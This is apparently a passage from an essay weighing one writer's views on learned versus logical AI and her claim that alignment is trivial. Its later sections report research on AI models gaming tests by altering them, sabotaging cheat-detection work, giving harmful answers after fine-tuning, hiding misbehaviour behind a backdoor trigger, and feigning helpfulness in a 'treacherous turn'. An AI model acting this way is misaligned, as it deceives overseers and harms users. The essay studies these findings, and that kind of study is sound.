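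Recent changes of direction in interpretability research give Anderson some support. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained why the team had turned to tasks it can test on today's models. Jack Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

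In one version of this translation, listed in Anthropic's research index for December 2025, researchers trained language models to answer questions in plain English about their own activations. In Anderson's terms, one learned intuition is interpreting another, without a human-written theory of the network. The translator may be as opaque as the network it interprets, but researchers can still test it with an ordinary scientific experiment. They can hide a fact in a model, ask the translator about it and count how often the answer is right.

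Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains instead that machine learning researchers don't do enough science. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes a system that was very good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers withheld the diagrams as a control, it could still answer the questions, because their wording was associated with the right answers. Mitchell also wants more replication and more attention to failures. If Anderson's slogan means that learned systems can't be studied scientifically, Mitchell's example counts against it, because a simple control experiment revealed what this system was doing.

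### Knowing how without a rationale

Philosophers describe what Anderson calls intuition as knowing how, which Gilbert Ryle distinguished from knowing that in the 1940s. One of his examples was a wit who makes good jokes but can't give a recipe for them. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) applies a version of this distinction to neural networks. It points out that builders of expert systems in the 1970s ran into the same difficulty, because the experts often couldn't say what rules they followed.

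The paper accepts that deep networks acquire know-how, but argues that they don't generally produce the "knowledge with a rationale" that a theory supports. In an example it takes from Leibniz, Greeks and Romans saw day turn to night within every 24 hours, and no amount of further observation at home would have shown them that this rule fails in the Arctic summer. An astronomer who knows why the sun sets can work out where it won't without going there.

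In the paper's more modern example, millions of phones record air pressure and rain. A falling pressure reading would predict rain very well, but a hacker who lowered the readings wouldn't make it rain. Anderson accepts that intuitive systems will sometimes be wrong. The harder problem is that a system with only know-how may give no warning when conditions have changed so much that its experience no longer applies.

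People can sometimes supply the missing rationale. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that how much scientists can learn from a model is limited by a lack of independent evidence connecting it to the thing it describes, not by its opacity. Doctors already have good reasons to think that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that sorts photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they can't follow its calculations.

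Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, wouldn't credit the network itself with understanding. Stuart counts some know-how as understanding, such as a radiologist's trained eye for tumours, but only if the person has worked for the skill, can control it and deserves praise for it. On that view, current AI can improve its users' understanding but has none of this kind itself. Anderson's tests of competence couldn't show whether a system has it, because two systems could perform identically while only one deserved praise. For her purposes, that is a reason to leave praise out of the definition of understanding.

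### Intuition before logic

Anderson hasn't always set intuition and logic so far apart. Imagining the Tenth Dimension's *Logic vs. Intuition* (2009) quotes her early website, where she called them two strategies for prediction and problem solving. She described logic as "not better, just different" and said some problems needed both. Her later description of old and new AI as near opposites leaves less room for combining the two.

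Reasoning models are such a combination. Developers start with an ordinary LLM and give it problems with answers that a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its working. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes every token in a right attempt somewhat more likely and every token in a wrong one somewhat less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, the scores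 are all equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek used this method to train a model called R1-Zero without first showing it examples of long reasoning. Its score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. During training, it began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps.

This result favors Anderson, because nobody programmed the rules of inference and the model was fluent before it learned to reason. The method also fits her maxim about variation and selection better than ordinary deep learning does, since the model produces varied attempts and training reinforces the ones that work. KDnuggets listed trial and error first among the mechanisms that Anderson might be exploring.

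Similarly, Yang Yue and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the original models, given enough attempts, could solve at least as many problems as the versions trained to reason. This suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities the models already had, at least in the fairly small models tested.

Explicit reasoning had got into these systems by other routes, though. LLMs learn from text that is full of people's proofs, worked examples and arguments. The program that marks the answers follows hand-written rules. And R1-Zero improved by working through problems at length, so quick, intuitive answers weren't enough.

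Mathematical work by AI models in 2026 makes the role of logic much clearer. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof both in ordinary mathematical form and in Lean, a formal language for proofs ("Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", October 2026). Earlier that month, the company had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026), about 45 percent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with checkable proof code.

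Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, someone writes the numbers as 2k and 2m, then shows that the sum is 2(k + m). A person would accept this at a glance, but Lean also needs the rule that allows the 2 to come outside the brackets. Lean's core is a fairly small program that people wrote by hand. It doesn't learn from examples or guess, so in Anderson's terms it belongs to the old kind of AI.

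The models had a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. Anderson could point out that logic was used to check a result that a learned system had already found, and that a network trained on examples produced every line of both versions. The second point is true of anything an LLM writes, so it doesn't show that intuition produced the proof and logic was only a formality. The first version was already an explicit argument in which each step had to follow from the ones before it.

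Checking matters a great deal when a machine produces hundreds of proofs at once. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In the Quanta interview, recorded before these results, Mitchell recalled a much older program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas and produced mostly junk, so a person had to pick out the interesting ideas. Lean can't do that sorting, but it can reject every proof with a false step, however fluent the writing is.

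It also gives reasons for these results, and *Deep Learning and Knowledge* found such reasons missing from most deep learning. Nobody can trace how the network came up with a proof, but the proof itself shows why the theorem is true, and anyone can check it.

In 2009 Anderson held that some problems need both strategies, which describes this way of working better than her later contrast does. Her claim that understanding comes first also has some support here. Lean can't check whether the formal statement at the top of a proof means the same as the conjecture mathematicians wanted to settle, so someone who understands the conjecture has to read the statement and decide.

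## Whether her account makes alignment trivial

Anderson thinks fears that AI will pursue harmful goals are about a kind of AI that developers no longer build. According to The Futurists' episode notes, she explained in an interview on 7 July 2023 why "AI alignment is trivial" and why "malevolent behavior must be intentionally programmed". In her later biography, she calls paperclip maximizers "old AI and now totally irrelevant". She also wrote a Substack post on alignment, which she summarised in a three-minute silent video. On 24 March 2025 she published another post, "AI Ethics", subtitled "Start From Epistemology".

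The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a very powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has nothing against people, but it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including what people need to live, because its goal gives it no reason to stop.

A more modest goal may not help. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) retell a version in which the AI must make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them but can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

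Anderson's reasoning, with the steps filled in, seems to be that this danger comes from writing the goal by hand. The programmer specifies only the number of paperclips and leaves out everything else people care about. An LLM starts with no such goal. It learns from human writing, which makes it obvious that someone asking for paperclips doesn't want the solar system dismantled. On this reasoning, if nobody gives the machine a goal that leaves out human concerns, someone must have put any harmful aim there on purpose.

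Even if malevolence did require a programmer, an AI could still do great harm without malevolence by pursuing an ordinary goal too literally, as the paperclip maximizer does. Her case therefore depends on whether learned systems avoid pursuing goals this way.

### The earlier dismissal of Friendly AI

Anderson dismissed the problem well before LLMs existed, in a December 2010 *H+ Magazine* article titled "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI". "Friendly AI" is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for advanced AI that reliably benefits people. Her solution seems to have been that the world's unpredictability limits every intelligence, and that an AI unable to foresee very much could not outwit everybody else.

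That argument is about how powerful an AI could become, while her 2023 claim is about what it would try to do. The 2010 argument is the weaker of the two, because an AI could be dangerous without being infallible, just as fallible people were able to build nuclear weapons. Her maxim about fallibility is also hard to reconcile with the word "trivial", since a system that is sometimes wrong about the world will presumably sometimes be wrong about what its users want.

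### What language models made easier

The best evidence for Anderson is how well LLMs understand ordinary requests. In his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far from the building as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Any good LLM can now explain what went wrong with that wish, although nobody gave it a list of everything people value about their mothers.

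Learning from text alone didn't make the models follow instructions. When OpenAI researchers asked the original GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That was a sensible continuation of the text but useless as an answer. Once a model had learned from human writing, though, getting it to follow instructions, at least, took little extra computing. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its answers, using less than 2 percent of the computing used for the original training. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion.

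Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defends a view close to Anderson's, that alignment is a disposition models inherit from the texts they learn from, and that later training selects among norms they have already absorbed. *Alignment will happen by default* reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour of current models, which it compares to "the world's smartest 12-year-old".

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more careful case in October 2023. He argued that people at MIRI had treated specifying human values as a major part of the problem, and that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people. Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He said MIRI had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand what people want, and that the hard part was giving it the same goals.

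Barnett thought this reply missed that LLMs follow instructions as well as understand them, and that they let people shut them down even though they can explain what shutting down means. In another exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worried about the same risks as Yudkowsky, answered that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from AI systems too weak to seize power. Bostrom called a later change for the worse a "treacherous turn". An AI might pretend to be helpful until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Or it might sincerely try to please its sponsor until it became clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

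Barnett saw no sign that current models were pretending, and Kokotajlo agreed that they weren't yet plotting. They also agreed that it was good news for models to acquire knowledge of the world before they became capable agents. A commenter on *Varieties of doom* says that although Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, his argument implied that the AI would lack this understanding early in its development. LLMs, the commenter adds, had it early, while developers could still easily retrain them.

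This change favours Anderson, but Barnett expressly denied that it makes the problem trivial. He wanted people to become significantly more optimistic. *Alignment is proven tractable* makes the same distinction, arguing that developers can now convey their intentions to a machine to some extent and so can begin to solve the problem.

Salib and Goldstein also think LLMs fit the older arguments badly. Those arguments often treated an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, but a system that imitates people is unlikely to end up with a random goal. They also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek money, power and survival because these are useful for almost any goal. Salib and Goldstein cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found some truth in this idea but not enough to make catastrophe the default outcome.

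### Harmful answers that nobody programmed

Anderson's claim about intentional programming is easier to test. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests. In each example the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of AI.

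The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans. When a user said they were bored, it might suggest taking a large dose of sleeping pills. The rate was about 6 percent on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, which is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

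A model trained on 6,000 examples of secure code gave no harmful answers, so further training on code wasn't the cause. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. It gave almost no harmful answers either. The difference seems to have been the apparent bad faith of an assistant that hid security holes from its users.

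The researchers intentionally trained the model on insecure code, and Anderson could say that this counts as programming something bad. But they didn't write the advice about sleeping pills or the remarks about enslaving humans, and the result surprised them. If "intentionally programmed" covers every unforeseen effect of the training examples, it no longer means much.

Her own theory explains the result fairly well. She holds that you can know a word by the company it keeps, and something similar may hold for conduct. The human writing that teaches a model what kindness is also contains many villains, and characters who secretly sabotage someone else's program tend to be bad in other ways too. A model that learns whole patterns could therefore pick up the character along with the code. OpenAI researchers found evidence for this in June 2025. They identified a pattern of internal activity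 that was strongly associated with morally dubious characters in the training text, and they could increase or reduce the harmful answers by changing it.

The same researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo most of the damage. That helps Anderson's case, since a problem so easily fixed may not be very deep. But someone has to notice the problem first. According to the Futurists' notes, she expects people to have "home-schooled" AI, which they would train on their own computers. Many people would then choose training examples, and most of them wouldn't run Betley's tests afterwards.

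She could also object that nobody would train a commercial assistant on thousands of security holes. Anthropic researchers addressed part of this objection in November 2025 by using coding tasks from the company's real training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, then rewarded it for passing the tests. The first step was still somewhat artificial. After the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, much as the security-class framing had in Betley's experiment.

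### How hand-written goals come back

Anderson's contrast between old and new AI worked best for models that only imitated text. Reasoning models get extra training that rewards correct answers. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that often looked alien to human players. Imitating text probably made LLMs more like people, but training for results could make them less so.

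The 16 attempts in DeepSeek's method show how this can happen. Suppose 4 attempts at a programming problem pass the tests. Three of them solve the problem, while the fourth alters the tests so that any answer will pass. The checking program gives all four a score of 1, so each gets the same adjustment of about +1.7, and training makes both the honest solutions and the cheating more likely. Nobody intended to reward cheating, but the programmer left "don't alter the tests" out of the definition of success.

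Anderson warns that programmers make this mistake when they decide which features of a problem matter. A checking program is a simplified, hand-written model of what its developers want. It can be nearly perfect for a proof in Lean but very poor for a request to make a company more successful. Her criticism of hand-written models is therefore a good reason to expect trouble with alignment, and developers can't avoid it just by training a network instead of writing rules.

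Cheating of this kind comes from further training towards goals, so Anderson could reasonably reply that the goals are to blame and that a system that only learned language would behave better. She may well be right. But the most capable AI systems have all had such training, and she can't count their success as support for her theory while blaming their faults on the goals alone. Users want agents that get things done, and companies will keep training them for results.

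Cosmos Institute offers a different defence, arguing that agents misbehave much as employees and students do when they have too much to do and too little supervision. It recommends clearer instructions, better review and rewards for people or agents who honestly report partial failure. This advice is sensible and fits a system that learned from human writing, but following it takes a lot of work. Managers of large organisations know that getting thousands of employees to pursue the right goals isn't trivial.

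Being humanlike doesn't guarantee that an AI system is safe. Salib and Goldstein note that people have broadly human values and still fight wars, partly because they compete for scarce resources and can't be sure what their rivals will do. They think humans and capable AI systems could end up in the same position. They propose legal as well as technical measures, including letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that both sides have more to gain from cooperating.

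Even if Anderson is right that intelligence has to come from experience, that doesn't settle what an intelligent system will pursue. Experience shapes a system's goals as well as its abilities, and her account explains why programmers needn't specify either in advance. It gives no reason to think that harmful goals would arise only if someone programmed them.

Learning also makes the goals harder to check. Someone could open the code of an old-fashioned program and read that it was maximizing paperclips. Nobody can yet reliably read goals from the weights of a large network, so developers depend heavily on watching what the network does.

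Betley's team showed how misleading that can be. They trained another version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the request. With the tag, it gave harmful answers to about half of the eight selected questions. Without it, the rate was below 0.1 percent, so a tester who didn't know about the tag could ask 500 questions and probably see nothing wrong.
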